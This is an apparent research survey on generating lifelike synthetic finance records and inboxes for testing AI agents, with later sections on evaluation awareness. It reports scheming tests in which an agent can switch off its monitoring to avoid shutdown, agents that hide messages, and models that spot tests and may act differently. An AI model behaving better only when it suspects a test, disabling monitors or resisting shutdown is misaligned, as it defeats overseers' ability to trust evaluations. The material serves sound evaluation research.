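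Reminding a model of the correct value can stop it from building on an earlier error. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, asked the small model Qwen3-8B to increase a counter by one at every step, then secretly added ten to one of its past answers. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number. When each later message began with the true count, the model returned to it within two steps in every run.

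Newer models are much better at this kind of work. In Sinha and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 could look up and add 2,176 numbers in a single answer and be right at least 80% of the time. A current reasoning model could probably keep two years of balances correct if that were its only task. But a program can do this exactly and with very little compute, so the model can be used to choose what the person buys instead.

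### A program that checks each day

PersonaLedger divides the work in this way. It starts with a persona from Nemotron-Personas, a public collection, and a model adds a financial profile that includes income level, credit limit, subscriptions and whether the person owns a car. The simulation then repeats these steps for each day:

1. The program assembles the current state, including balances, bills due, the date and how long ago the person last bought groceries or fuel.
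2. It puts this state into a prompt, along with the conversation from the past seven days.
3. The model plans the person's day and proposes transactions.
4. The program checks the proposals against its rules and recalculates the balances.
5. If a proposal breaks a rule, the program tells the model what went wrong and asks for a correction. Otherwise, it updates the state and moves on to the next day.

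For example, Netflix charges $15.99 to the card of a persona called Michael at midnight on New Year's Day. That afternoon, he meets friends at a sports bar and takes an Uber for $11.52 because he doesn't own a car. After a pizza at home, he pays $14.95 for a Spanish course because he hopes to become a medical interpreter.

The program charges subscriptions itself, so the model can't omit them. For a retired manager called Jonathan, it charges $15.49 for Netflix on the 25th of each month. His electricity bill is due on the 1st and varies around an average of $120. But the list of these charges comes from the profile written at the start, and Yuan and colleagues don't explain how subscriptions that the model adds later get onto it. A program that searched for new subscriptions by type would miss Michael's Spanish course, because its type is "shopping".

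### The rules and one rejected payment

In PersonaLedger, people make their purchases by credit card and pay the card bill from their cash. The main rules are:

| Rule | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Cash | New cash = old cash + income − card payment |
| Card balance | New balance = old balance + spending − card payment + interest + fees |
| Credit limit | 0 ≤ new balance ≤ limit |
| Due date | Payment date ≤ due date, or the next plan must include a late fee and interest |
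| Subscriptions | One charge in every billing period until the person cancels or pauses |
| Solvency | Total outflows ≤ total inflows + starting cash + available credit |

The solvency rule applies over a period the user chooses. If a plan would break the rule, the program rejects the plan with a warning. If the person's checking account still falls below its permitted overdraft, the simulation ends and the program labels that person illiquid.

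As an example of these rules, suppose Teresa begins with $1,400.00 in cash, owes $212.40 on her card and has a credit limit of $2,000.

| Date | Proposed entry | Cash afterwards | Card balance afterwards | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thu 24 Sept | Brackett House, $339.72 | $1,400.00 | $552.12 | Accepted |
| Fri 25 Sept | Music subscription, $11.99 | $1,400.00 | $564.11 | Charged by the program |
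| Mon 28 Sept | Card payment, $800.00 | $600.00 | −$235.89 | Rejected |
| Mon 28 Sept | Card payment, $564.11 | $835.89 | $0.00 | Accepted |
| Wed 30 Sept | Wages, $1,650.00 | $2,485.89 | $0.00 | Accepted |

The $800 payment would take the card balance below zero, so the program discards the entry and keeps the balances from 25 September. It sends the model the amount Teresa owes, $564.11, and the model generates a payment for that amount instead. Without the check, her cash would be $235.89 too low from then on.

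The program could also correct a simple overpayment without calling the model. The model is more useful when Teresa can't afford everything in her plan and the correction depends on whether she would buy cheaper shoes or skip dinner.

Yuan and colleagues don't report how often their program rejected a plan or how often the model repaired it. The best evidence that this kind of feedback works comes from *FinBalance* (Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which gave models invoices, bank statements and other documents from invented businesses and asked for accounting entries and a final balance sheet. The balance sheets DeepSeek Chat wrote itself were right only 6.7% of the time, compared with 47.3% when a program totalled the model's entries.

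The team then showed models the differences between their balance sheets and their own entries, and gave them one chance to revise. After revising, three models produced correct balance sheets 30 to 33 percentage points more often. The feedback didn't include any correct answers.

### How realistic is the spending?

The PersonaLedger release contains about 30 million transactions from more than 23,000 invented people, covering an average of two years per person. The median transaction is $25.67, and the data includes nearly 75,000 merchant names. About 5.7% of the people become illiquid.

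As evidence of realism, Yuan and colleagues show that average spending rises with education, is higher for car owners, and peaks in middle age. It is also slightly higher on Fridays and Saturdays and in December. Holiday spending is about average but varies more than on other days, which makes sense if some people stay home while others shop. Illiquid people's card balances also swing more sharply.

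Some of these patterns follow almost directly from the prompts. The profile describes a person's spending habits, so a "spender" spending more than a "survivor" mostly shows that the model followed its instructions. The age pattern is better evidence because the team didn't write a rule for it, but it is only a general trend.

The most important missing evidence is a comparison with real ledgers. Capital One has many and might be able to publish summary statistics without exposing any customer's records. Useful statistics would include the time between supermarket visits, the share of purchases at familiar shops, and how often people pay their card bill.

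Two patterns in the release may be unrealistic, even though both can pass every accounting rule. The release contains 1.9 million card payments, or about 3.4 per person per month, although a card with a monthly statement needs only one. To create occasional large expenses, the program also has a 10% chance each day of triggering a random event, such as a broken appliance. That would be about 36 events a year, which seems far too many.

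Yuan and colleagues describe earlier rule-based programs that drew transactions at random or followed hand-written patterns, which gave limited variety. Neural networks trained on real transactions could reproduce common patterns, but they needed private data and often broke accounting rules. PaySim simulated mobile payments using a month of logs from a service in an African country, according to Baselight's *financial fraud detection dataset*. In that version of the data, fraudulent transactions are cancelled, so the balance columns are unsuitable for studying fraud. Profile-based generators are still in use. One produced the 15 million card transactions in *CreditTransAct* (2026), drawing on details such as a customer's usual spending and account age.

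### Matching receipts to charges

PersonaLedger produces card records but no emails. Each entry has a time, a merchant name and type, an amount, and a note of whether the card was present. To use these entries in a fake account, a tester has to add matching receipts, refund notices and statements.

The safest approach is to generate all of these from the same event and give each one that event's identifier. A program can then compare them:

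- The receipt and the charge must have the same amount, to the cent, unless the event log explains the difference.
- They must refer to the same merchant, even if the bank shortens "Brackett House, Pittsburgh" to "BRACKETT HSE PGH".
- The delay must be plausible. A hotel might charge the card immediately, while a refund takes several days to arrive.
- The statement must include every entry posted in its period, and its closing balance must follow from its opening balance.

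Amounts alone aren't enough to match receipts to charges, because two visits to the same café can cost the same, and a shop that sends an order in two parcels may charge for each separately. The program can use event identifiers to make the match. The agent won't see those identifiers, so the visible records still need enough detail for it to match receipts to charges.

Delays can also change the correct answer to a task. Brackett House emails Teresa about her $169.86 refund on Wednesday 21 October, and the money reaches her card on Friday. If her statement closes on Thursday, it should not show the refund. An agent asked that evening whether the hotel has paid her back should answer that the hotel has promised the refund but the money hasn't arrived. If the generator posted the refund when the email was sent, this question would be too easy.

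PersonaLedger's published rules would need changing to handle that refund. The card formula has no term for refunds, and the balance can't go below zero. If Teresa owed only $100 when the hotel refunded her, the correct balance would be −$69.86, meaning the card company owed her money. The rule that caught her overpayment would reject this valid entry. A better rule would allow a negative balance after a refund but still reject a payment larger than the debt.

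Templates work well for receipts and statements because real ones usually come from templates too. The program can insert the amounts without making the text less realistic, leaving the model to write messages such as Teresa's complaint about the hot water. Transactions that the agent makes during the test also need matching receipts, as MYPCBENCH's food orders have.

### A $200 credit and its causes

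Flynt's OrgForge shows how to connect an amount to the events behind it. In one example, a customer called Acme Corp receives a $200 credit on its invoice because of an outage. Flynt traces the credit through the event log:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Day 8, 09:15 | A fault in Redis, a data storage system, starts the outage |
| Day 8, 09:18 | Acme depends on Redis, so its support ticket becomes urgent |
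| Day 8, 09:20 | The program marks Acme's contract renewal as at risk |
| Day 8, 11:42 | Acme sends a complaint by email |
| Day 10, 23:32 | The outage ends after 62.3 hours |
| After the simulation | The program creates an invoice with the credit |

Acme pays $60,000 a year, or $5,000 a month. Its contract gives a credit of 2% of the monthly price for each day of an outage after the first. The outage touched three calendar days, so two count:

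$5,000 × 0.02 × 2 = $200

The credit depends on how a day is defined. An agent that subtracted 24 hours from the 62.3-hour outage would get about 1.6 days and a credit of $160. The invoice therefore includes the number of days and the rate as well as the total. It doesn't give the cause of the outage, which the agent has to find in other documents.

The example also gets a date wrong. Flynt places the company's report on the outage on Day 9, but the outage didn't end until late on Day 10. This may be only a slip in the paper, but dates need checking as well as sums. OrgForge also stops at the invoice and produces no bank records. A complete set of records would show Acme paying $4,800 for the month, and an agent that expected $5,000 would need the credit to explain the difference.

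### Adding a mismatch on purpose

When a test needs a deliberate mismatch, it is best to make the records agree and then add the error. FinBalance's program does this for 23 kinds of mismatch, including a wrong invoice total and a conflicting closing balance.

The feedback that helps a model balance its accounts shouldn't run after this step. In FinBalance, it made some models worse at identifying deliberate contradictions, with Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy falling by 52 percentage points. Tumpati and colleagues suggest that showing the models differences in their totals pushed them to reconcile the documents when they should have reported a problem. A model generating Teresa's records could "correct" a charge that the tester made wrong on purpose.

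People can also add mismatches by hand, but the work is expensive. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) describes ten invented companies, each built with an average of 14 accounting experts. Each company's specification lists all its deliberate contradictions. On tasks that involved reconciling two sources, the best model, Claude Fable 5, met 59.4% of the grading criteria.

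## How much noise does a lifelike inbox need?

A fake account whose transactions balance to the cent can still look unrealistic if its inbox lacks the unneeded mail that fills real ones. Wang and colleagues measured part of the difference by comparing PersonaTrace's emails with mail from real people.

| | PersonaTrace | Enron | Private inboxes | Private inboxes without spam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
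| Links per email | 0.25 | 0.00 | 13.70 | 7.69 |
| Average length | 1,438 | 2,003 | 10,036 | 5,814 |
| Similarity between emails | 0.209 | 0.280 | 0.207 | 0.209 |
| Model judge's score out of 5 | 4.79 | 4.07 | Not judged | Not judged |

The paper gives no unit for length, but the figures would make sense as character counts. The judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, preferred PersonaTrace to all three collections of human-written mail it rated. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign of superior realism, but real mail should have come first if the score measured realism.

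The judge's instructions cover tone, fluency, coherence, informativeness and engagement, but not whether anyone would plausibly receive the email. PersonaTrace's biggest lead over Enron was in engagement, at 4.09 to 2.71, but real emails such as password resets aren't engaging. Another synthetic dataset, containing only emails about satellites passing close to each other, scored even higher, at 4.64.

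PersonaTrace also prompts the model to produce a "polished, improved version" of an email after the critics comment on it. If Owen had emailed "dinner was 92 with tip so 46 for you, no rush", a few rounds of revision would probably have added a greeting, capital letters and a sign-off.

Privacy rules kept the team from showing the private mail to the judge, so the most useful comparison is missing.

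### What the diversity scores miss

Wang and colleagues also measured how varied the emails were. They turned each email into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and calculated three scores:

- **Pairwise correlation** is the average correlation between the embeddings of two emails. The table above lists it as similarity.
- **Remote-clique** is the average distance between two embeddings, based on the angle between them.
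- **Entropy** shows how evenly the emails spread out. The program flattens the embeddings onto a map, divides it into 25 squares and checks how evenly the emails fill them.

The first two scores add up to about 1 for all ten email datasets in the paper, so they count as one piece of evidence. PersonaTrace's three scores are almost identical to those of the private mail, although the private emails have 54 times as many links. The generated emails cover a realistic range of topics but don't have the form of real mail.

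The scores also describe emails sampled from a whole dataset. If one invented person received only invoices and another only party invitations, the dataset could still look diverse. A tester would learn more by measuring each inbox separately, including the share of automated mail, the number of messages per sender and the share left unread.

### Where clutter comes from

Mixing different types of mail makes more sense than adding eight links to every email, which would match the average for private mail without spam but would also put eight links in each of Owen's messages. If personal emails average 0.25 links and newsletters and receipts average 25, an inbox with 30% automated mail would average about 7.7 links per email.

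Each kind of clutter needs its own method, and the event log should record what it is.

| Clutter | How to produce it | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Newsletters and receipts | One template per sender, on a schedule or after a purchase | The sender and any purchase |
| Spam | Templates with senders outside the social graph | That it is spam |
| Small talk | A model writes about shared interests | Who took part |
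| Unanswered mail | The program skips some replies | That nobody replied |
| Duplicates | The program resends or forwards a message | Which copy is current |
| Typos and nicknames | A list of habits for each person | Whom each nickname refers to |
| Stale contacts | An old number stays in the contacts after a change | When it stopped working |
| Uneven hours and bursts | The program draws times from a weekly rhythm, with replies close together | The times |

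Newsletter templates have to copy the form of real newsletters, including their links. When Wang and colleagues replaced all of PersonaTrace's generated text with templates, the average number of links per email fell to 0.06.

*Claw-Anything* (2026), a benchmark for personal assistants, also simulates actions that people start and abandon. Some, such as glancing at the calendar, appear only in activity logs. Others leave a discarded draft or a deleted note in the app. *PersonaBench* (2025), a set of test questions about invented people's private data, tells the model to keep personal details and preferences out of its small talk so that a chat about the weather doesn't accidentally change the answer to a question.

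### Small talk and silence in the event log

In OrgForge, Flynt gives each employee a daily chance of starting a chat that has nothing to do with work. The topic depends on the participants' shared interests, their stress and the time of day. A 60-day run with 41 employees at the start produced 357 of these chats. They have their own event type in the log, so a tester can check whether a search system returned small talk when it should have found a decision.

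Customers write only when they have a reason, such as an outage in a product they depend on or a contract due for renewal within 60 days. If a customer uses Kafka and PostgreSQL and only Redis fails, the program sends no complaint from that customer. A missing email was therefore never sent, whereas in a real archive it might have been lost. This lets testers ask an agent which affected customers never got in touch and check whether its answer is right.

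Flynt also has the company fail to act on about 15% of customer emails, and the log records each case. The 60-day run contains only six such cases, among 277 incoming emails from customers and vendors. Six would fit a 15% rate if about 40 of those emails came from customers, but the paper doesn't give the number of customer emails.

In Teresa's account, the same approach would distinguish a friend she forgot to answer from one she seems to have ignored only because the generator failed to write her reply. If an agent is asked "who am I ignoring?", the log must list the first friend, and the generator must not have left out any replies by mistake.

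### Repeated names and a uniform style

Language models tend to reuse the same names. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) studied 44,782 stories by 20 models, in which names such as Elara and Elias recurred. It measured the chance that two characters picked at random from a set of stories share a first name. A name that appears *c* times among *N* characters contributes *c*(*c* − 1) / [*N*(*N* − 1)] to that chance. For ten characters including three Elaras and two Eliases, with no other repeats, the chance is (6 + 2) / 90, or about 9%.

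With ordinary prompts, the average chance of two first names matching was 7.3%. At that rate, if a model named 50 contacts in separate requests, about 89 of the 1,225 possible pairs would share a first name. Models may choose names differently for a dental practice in Ohio than for a fantasy story. But if names repeat often, an agent told to pay Elias could find several contacts with that name, and the repetition might also suggest that the account is a test.

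Banning the overused names only made models overuse others, and it more than halved the share of names found in civil registers. In a better method, the model wrote the story with placeholders and proposed several sets of names. A program then favoured sets whose names the model had rarely used, which cut the chance of a match to 0.4%. However, only 42% to 69% of the resulting names were in the registers, depending on the language.

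PersonaTrace has the model choose names. For a fake account, a simpler method would be to have a program draw first names from public birth records for the right sex and year, and surnames from census tables, in proportion to how common they are. Some names would still repeat, as in a real office with two Jessicas. The program would also have to give relatives suitable surnames and avoid unlikely combinations of first name and surname.

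Tables can't fix repeated phrases. Mozo Quesada and colleagues list some that models overuse in fiction, such as "a shimmer of light", and generated emails have the same problem if everyone's messages open and close alike. To prevent this, OrgForge adds *voice cards* to the prompt, which are short descriptions of how each person writes. A card reflects the person's character, current stress and situation. It mentions their interests only for small talk and their bad habits only when there is friction. Customers and vendors get cards too, with a mood based on how satisfied they are.

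Flynt doesn't test whether the cards make people sound different. They may not, because earlier research cited by Mozo Quesada and colleagues found that detailed personas alone don't make a model's vocabulary more varied. A tester could remove the names from the messages and see whether a classifier can still identify who wrote each one. A program could also apply some writing habits directly, such as putting all of Owen's texts in lower case.

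### When a mismatch is noise and when it is an error

Lifelike accounts contain mismatches, but the event log has to record them. Suppose Teresa's calendar says that Owen will pick her up at 4 p.m. on Friday 16 October. That morning he texts, "make it 5, work thing". The agent's task is to tell Teresa when to be ready.

| | Realistic noise | Error in the data |
|---|---|---|
| Event log | Owen moves the pick-up from 4 to 5 | The pick-up is at 4 |
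| Owen's text | "make it 5, work thing" | "make it 5, work thing" |
| Calendar | 4 p.m. | 4 p.m. |
| Answer key | 5 p.m. | 4 p.m. |
| Result for an agent that answers 5 | Pass | Fail |

The agent sees the same records in both cases and gives the same sensible answer. In the first, Teresa forgot to update her calendar, as people do. In the second, the model made up a delay while writing Owen's text, so the test penalises an agent for reading carefully.

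PersonaTrace's profiles list nicknames for the main person, so a checker could accept "Tess" for Teresa if it is on her list. If the model writing an email invents "Terry" instead, the agent may reasonably take Terry for someone else.

Typos need limits too. A program can safely misspell "tomorrow", but changing "46" to "64" alters the debt. As with deliberate mismatches, the program should add noise only after the records agree, and it should log each change.

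### Does clutter make agents fail?

Noise often lowers an agent's success rate, though the effect depends on the kind of noise and on the agent. Claw-Anything has 200 tasks, each with an average of about 192,000 words of records and activity logs covering several months. Its generator builds up a person's life in rounds, and the paper varied the share of rounds that added irrelevant events. Success fell steadily as that share rose, and also fell with longer histories and more conflicts between apps.

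The agents still needed the history. On tasks that depended on it, they succeeded 21% of the time with the activity logs and never without them. The most common failure was finding the right information and then not acting on it properly, so clutter wasn't the main obstacle.

PersonaBench varied the amount of noise more precisely, with irrelevant material making up 0%, 30%, 50% or 70% of the generated data. It asked 582 questions about 15 invented people. At the highest noise level, the number of conversations rose from 1,116 to 3,810, but the ones containing answers were still there. As noise increased, both the search for relevant passages and the final answers got steadily worse.

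At 50% noise, GPT-4o recalled 24% of the correct details with the best search system and 44% when given the right passages directly. So finding the passages was a large part of the problem, but not all of it. The models tested are old now, and the search system could return only a fixed number of passages.

The clearest figures come from files rather than email. *DuMateBench* (Niu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt 200 tasks from real user sessions and added outdated versions, duplicates, conflicting values and corrupted content. Its highest setting added distractors for every file in the workspace, up to ten per task. The five agents all used Claude Opus 4.8, with different software around it.

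| Agent | Score with no added noise | Score with high noise |
|---|---|---|
| DuMate | 85.5 | 83.8 |
| Hermes | 81.8 | 61.7 |
| Claude Code | 81.4 | 62.9 |
| OpenCode | 79.8 | 69.4 |
| OpenClaw | 58.2 | 48.7 |

The software evidently matters a lot. DuMate's small loss is impressive, but the tasks came from its own users, which may have given it an advantage.

*Proactive Agent Research Environment* (2026), a simulator for assistants that offer help unprompted, sent agents two, four or six irrelevant notifications a minute. Claude's success rate held steady, while GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash did noticeably worse. *AgentNoiseBench* (2026) found that noise in the results of an agent's tools did much more damage than noise in the user's instructions. An agent reads an inbox through its tools, so noise in the inbox reaches it as noise in tool results.

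Other results suggest that quantity alone may do little harm. In iPrefBench, Ning and colleagues gave agents different amounts of the user's history. With the 50 most relevant events, Qwen3.8-27B's score on inferring preferences rose from 35% to 63%. Adding the rest of the history neither raised nor lowered the score, and agents asked fewer unnecessary questions. *DynamicMCPBench* (2026) filled the list of available tools with alternatives, including some with the same names as the right tools, and accuracy stayed flat across five models.

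One explanation is that capable agents can ignore irrelevant records but struggle with outdated or conflicting ones that look like the answer. None of these experiments compares the two kinds of clutter in the same inbox, so this hasn't been tested directly. If it is true, an old text about a different dinner would make Teresa's account a harder test than 500 newsletters would.

### The case for a small, clean inbox

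Tasks can be difficult even without clutter. Singh and colleagues put only 65 messages in EmailBench's mailbox, but the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, passed 33.5% of the tasks. Almost all its tool calls worked, but it often chose the wrong records or stopped early. Some of the difficulty came from the test itself. For instance, the mailbox doesn't fully update after the agent changes something, which can mislead an agent that checks its own work.

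Small inboxes are also easier to control. In *Et Tu, Brute?*, the ten emails have the same subject lines whether an invented person is high or low on a given trait. Only the bodies differ, so an agent has to open an email to learn about the trait. The researchers can stop it from opening any, to check whether the subject lines alone affect its behaviour. Hundreds of extra emails would make it harder to tell what the agent had inferred and from which emails.

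*Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) shows how realism can make grading harder. It uses six handwritten inboxes of 20 messages each to test whether agents hide messages on a particular topic, such as billing complaints. The researchers left out any complaint that the user would be right to archive. A real inbox would contain some, but an agent that archived one correctly would look the same as an agent hiding it.

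Failures in a cluttered account are also harder to explain, partly because agents are sensitive to changes that shouldn't matter. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026), Claude completed 61.2% of tasks in all three attempts when the environment stayed the same, but 55.7% when two of the attempts had purely cosmetic changes. If an agent fails after a tester adds 1,000 emails, one of the emails may have misled it, or it may have reacted to an incidental change in the inbox.

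Clutter also creates more ways to reach the right answer. Claw-Anything therefore bases its pass mark mainly on the outcome and gives the model that writes each grader the facts of the task without the noise.

However, some tests need a full inbox. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) studies whether agents forget instructions when a system shortens their working text to save space. In its inbox experiment, the user tells the agent to wait for approval before deleting anything. The agent then reads up to 25 complete emails at a time, gradually filling the space for its working text, which ten short emails wouldn't do.

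The same records can also be clutter in one task and evidence in another. MYPCBENCH includes 402 food-delivery orders, which are a distraction when Michael wants to book a flight but the only way to work out what he usually tips. Jang and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 fully solved 82% of the 11 tasks that involved inferring a habit like this, so a long history isn't necessarily an obstacle for a strong agent.

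Testers can get much of the benefit of both designs by running each task in a clean and a cluttered version of the same account. If the event log labels the noise, a program can remove it without changing the records the task needs. Suppose an agent pays Owen correctly in the clean version but pays another friend in the cluttered one. The tester can add the newsletters back to the clean version, then the small talk, then the texts about other dinners, repeating the task several times at each stage to see which causes the mistake.

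## Do agents notice invented data, and does it change what they do?

Suppose an attacker writes to Teresa's agent from an unknown number, claims to be Owen and asks for $400. The agent refuses, and the tester records that it can resist fraud. But the agent may have refused because something in the account looked fake and it guessed that it was being tested and was expected to refuse, in which case it might have paid if the account were real.

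Lifelike data is worth paying for if evaluation awareness changes behaviour in this way and the data makes agents less suspicious. If agents behave the same whether or not they recognise a test, the money would be better spent on more tasks.

### Three ways to measure evaluation awareness

The simplest measure is how often a model mentions a test in its reasoning. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a lower bound, because a model can recognise a test without saying so. Some developers also hide their models' reasoning or provide only a summary, which leaves less to search.

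Researchers can instead ask a model whether a transcript comes from a test. The question itself suggests a test, since people rarely ask it during ordinary work. Models also sometimes mistake real work for a test. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated transcripts from 0 (certainly a test) to 10 (certainly real), and it confidently rated some real programming sessions as tests.

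Kissane and colleagues prefer to show the model two transcripts, one from a test and one from real use, and ask which is more realistic. The *realism win rate* is the share of pairs in which the model picks the test. If the model picks a test transcript over 5 of 25 real ones, that transcript's win rate is 20%. A test the model couldn't distinguish from real use would score about 50%.

This measure depends heavily on the choice of real transcripts. If they are all routine programming sessions, the model can pick out a test about blackmail just from its dramatic subject, however good the invented data is. The measure also shows what a model can detect after being told that one of the two transcripts is a test, which Ahlqvist and colleagues consider closer to an upper bound.

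Different measures of whether a model notices a test can give very different results. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) examined GPT-5.2 in tests for scheming, which means covertly pursuing a goal that the people in charge wouldn't want. The model's reasoning mentioned a test in 26.8% of cases, but when fresh copies of GPT-5.2 were shown the transcripts and asked, they classified 99.99% as tests.

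Researchers can also look for signs of test awareness inside a model. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations. For every model in the study, a probe could separate tests from ordinary use with a score above 0.7, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This shows that the models represent the difference, but not that they act on it. To check such methods, researchers also need known cases of unspoken awareness. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model built to add an unrelated marker to its answer whenever it classifies its situation as a test, without mentioning the test.

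### Which clues models name

*It's hard to make scheming evals look realistic for LLMs* (Ivanov and Kadochnikov, 2025) studies scenarios written by Apollo Research, which tests AI models for scheming. In a typical scenario, an agent learns from a company memo that management's goal conflicts with the goal in its instructions. It also learns that a monitoring system will shut it down if it disobeys management, and that it can edit the file that controls the monitoring. The scenario tests whether the agent switches the monitoring off.

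Claude 3.7 Sonnet read the scenarios and estimated the probability that each was a test. Its estimates were between 0.9 and 0.98, compared with mostly between 0.1 and 0.35 for real prompts that the researchers had used with agents.

The table lists the reasons Claude gave and how often it gave each. The last column shows whether each clue is in the *data*, where better records could remove it, or in the *plot*, the situation the test puts the agent in.

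| Reason | Frequency | Where the clue is |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions that contradict each other | 97% | Plot |
| Threats to the AI if it doesn't comply | 89% | Plot |
| Monitoring tools and suspicious technical details | 83% | Both |
| Embedded documents and emails that people don't usually share with an AI | 74% | Data |
| A scenario that seems designed to test alignment | 69% | Plot |
| Resemblance to an attempt to manipulate the model | 54% | Plot |
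| Unrealistic internal communications with sensitive information | 49% | Data |
| File paths and details that seem planted to test for leaks | 43% | Data |
| An artificial ethical dilemma | 37% | Plot |
| Everything a perfect test case needs | 31% | Both |

In Teresa's account, data clues might include a contact list with many people named Elara, a reply dated before the message it answers, or an inbox whose oldest email is from the day before the test. A plot clue might be a stranger who threatens to delete the agent unless it hands over Teresa's medical records. That threat would be just as unusual if the invented data had no flaws.

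Ivanov and Kadochnikov tried to repair the scenarios by giving Claude's reasons to another instance of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which rewrote the text but kept the central conflict. The estimates didn't fall. They then doubled the length twice with extra documents and irrelevant chatter, softened the dilemma, changed the user's goal midway, and added jargon and typos. Together, these changes lowered the estimates only to between 0.80 and 0.90.

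That is discouraging for anyone hoping to disguise a test with clutter. The plot seems to have been the main obstacle. One of the researchers reports in the comments that the judge stopped seeing a test when the editor was free to drop the conflict. But the scenarios were short texts, not accounts with years of history, and the study relied on one model that is now old. Another commenter had found that Claude's estimates tend to drop suddenly once a scenario is realistic enough, so a small decrease could be real progress. Claude's reasons may also be justifications it produced only because someone had raised the possibility of a test.

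Accurate data can look fake too. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025) explains that models are sometimes so confused about the date that Apollo has to set a scenario at the time the model expects. In one test, OpenAI's o4-mini had to learn something about its successor, but it didn't believe that any model called o4 or o5 existed, so Apollo changed the whole setup until the model found it plausible.

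Teresa's trip in October 2026 might therefore look invented to a model whose training data ended in 2025. With a generator like Eon's, a tester could move her whole history back a year by changing the generator's "today" date, then check whether the model is less likely to treat the data as invented.

### Repairing names, places and props

Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic, tests models without a prepared account. An *auditor* model invents a scenario from a short written instruction, plays the user and makes up the results of the tested model's tool calls.

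Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) introduced two fixes. A classifier checks each of the auditor's actions and triggers a rewrite of any that look implausible. The team also revised the instructions by hand, adding specific and varied names and places, removing phrases that implied a lack of oversight, and making temptations appear later and less obviously.

On Claude models, the revised instructions reduced evaluation awareness by a median of 21.7%, the classifier reduced it by 37.2%, and the two together reduced it by 47.3%. These are relative reductions, so using both would lower a rate of 20% to about 10.5%. The new names and places were only some of the revisions, and Anthropic doesn't report their effect separately. Most models misbehaved about as often as before. Several took fewer unrequested actions, probably because they missed or ignored the subtler temptations.

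Kissane and colleagues gave Petri's auditor real materials to copy, including system prompts, tool definitions and code. In their five scenarios, an agent had to fix a bug without changing the tests, but one check was impossible to pass. The average realism win rate rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, and the model that judged the transcripts called them "too clean" much less often.

It did point to inconsistent tool results slightly more often, probably because the richer environment was harder for the auditor to keep track of. Combining the real materials with an event log like OrgForge's might reduce this problem.

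The real materials helped much less in a scenario where an agent learns that it will be shut down and has a chance to prevent it. The win rate stayed near zero until the team rewrote the scenario, which raised it to 15.0%. Adding the real materials to the rewritten version raised it only to 19.3%. A tester with a similarly extreme plot would probably gain more from making the story more ordinary than from adding more emails.

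Ahlqvist and colleagues had a copy of the tested model criticise the auditor's planned actions. The auditor then revised them, and the tested model chose the version that looked most like real use.

| Tested model | Realism win rate before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

Opus 4.8 could still identify the test in 93% of pairs. The method also made the auditor stray from its instructions, especially with GPT-5.5 as the critic. The gains remained in scenarios that stayed on topic.

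An ordinary scenario isn't enough either. When the team recreated 50 real programming tasks, neither this method nor running the model inside its usual coding software raised the win rate above 20% for Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.8. Because the requests were real, the remaining clues must have come from the simulated environment or from how the auditor continued the conversation.

### Tests that begin as real conversations

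Williams and colleagues at OpenAI took most of the scenario from real conversations between users and an earlier model instead of inventing it. They removed identifying information, cut each conversation off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. OpenAI piloted this method before releasing GPT-5.4.

When asked, GPT-5.2 classified 5.12% of these simulated conversations as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations and 98.9% to 100% of traditional tests, depending on the type of test. Many of the clues in the traditional tests came from their format, such as exam-style questions. The real conversations misclassified as tests often involved people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

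Conversations are easier to reuse than the accounts an agent acts on, because testers can't let an unreleased agent send mail from the original user's inbox. For programming agents, the OpenAI team had a second model simulate the results of tool calls. A judge then compared the real ending of each session with a simulated one and mistook the simulation for the real ending in 11.6% of pairs.

The team next gave the simulating model the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool results and read-only access to network services. The share rose to 49.5%, almost exactly the rate expected from guessing. Similar resources might help a model simulate an inbox, though the study did not test one.

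This result is the best evidence so far for the view that testers should start from real records, but it relied on about 120,000 sessions by OpenAI employees, which few outside testers could match. Real conversations also rarely contain the emergencies and temptations that many safety tests need. Williams and colleagues note that a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million.

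LURE, a later project by Ivanov and a colleague, addresses this by replaying real agent sessions and adding a test prompt at the end. Ivanov describes the tests as indistinguishable from production data, while Ahlqvist and colleagues say more cautiously that the tests approach the realism of genuine conversations.

### Suspicious clocks and messages in an invented office

*Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) provides the evidence closest to a fake personal account. In it, the personal agents of four colleagues at an invented company divide up two pieces of work. Two of the agents learn from old private messages that their users refuse to work with a colleague called Bob, who has harassed them. When other agents ask for reasons, these two can't simultaneously be honest, keep the secret and get the task they want.

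Taraz and colleagues examined the reasoning of seven open-weight models over 70 runs with five agents each. An initial check flagged 140 of the 350 agents for evaluation awareness, but many of their remarks accurately described their situation, such as "I'm event-driven". A second check removed those remarks.

| What the agent treated as constructed | Number of agents |
|---|---|
| The situation, the people or the data | 90 (26%) |
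| Only the way the environment ran, mostly its clock | 38 (11%) |
| Nothing | 222 (63%) |

The office clock moved forward with every tool call, and one agent worked out that checking for new messages about 48 times would use up four minutes. A sandbox whose clock runs at normal speed would remove that clue, but tests would take longer.

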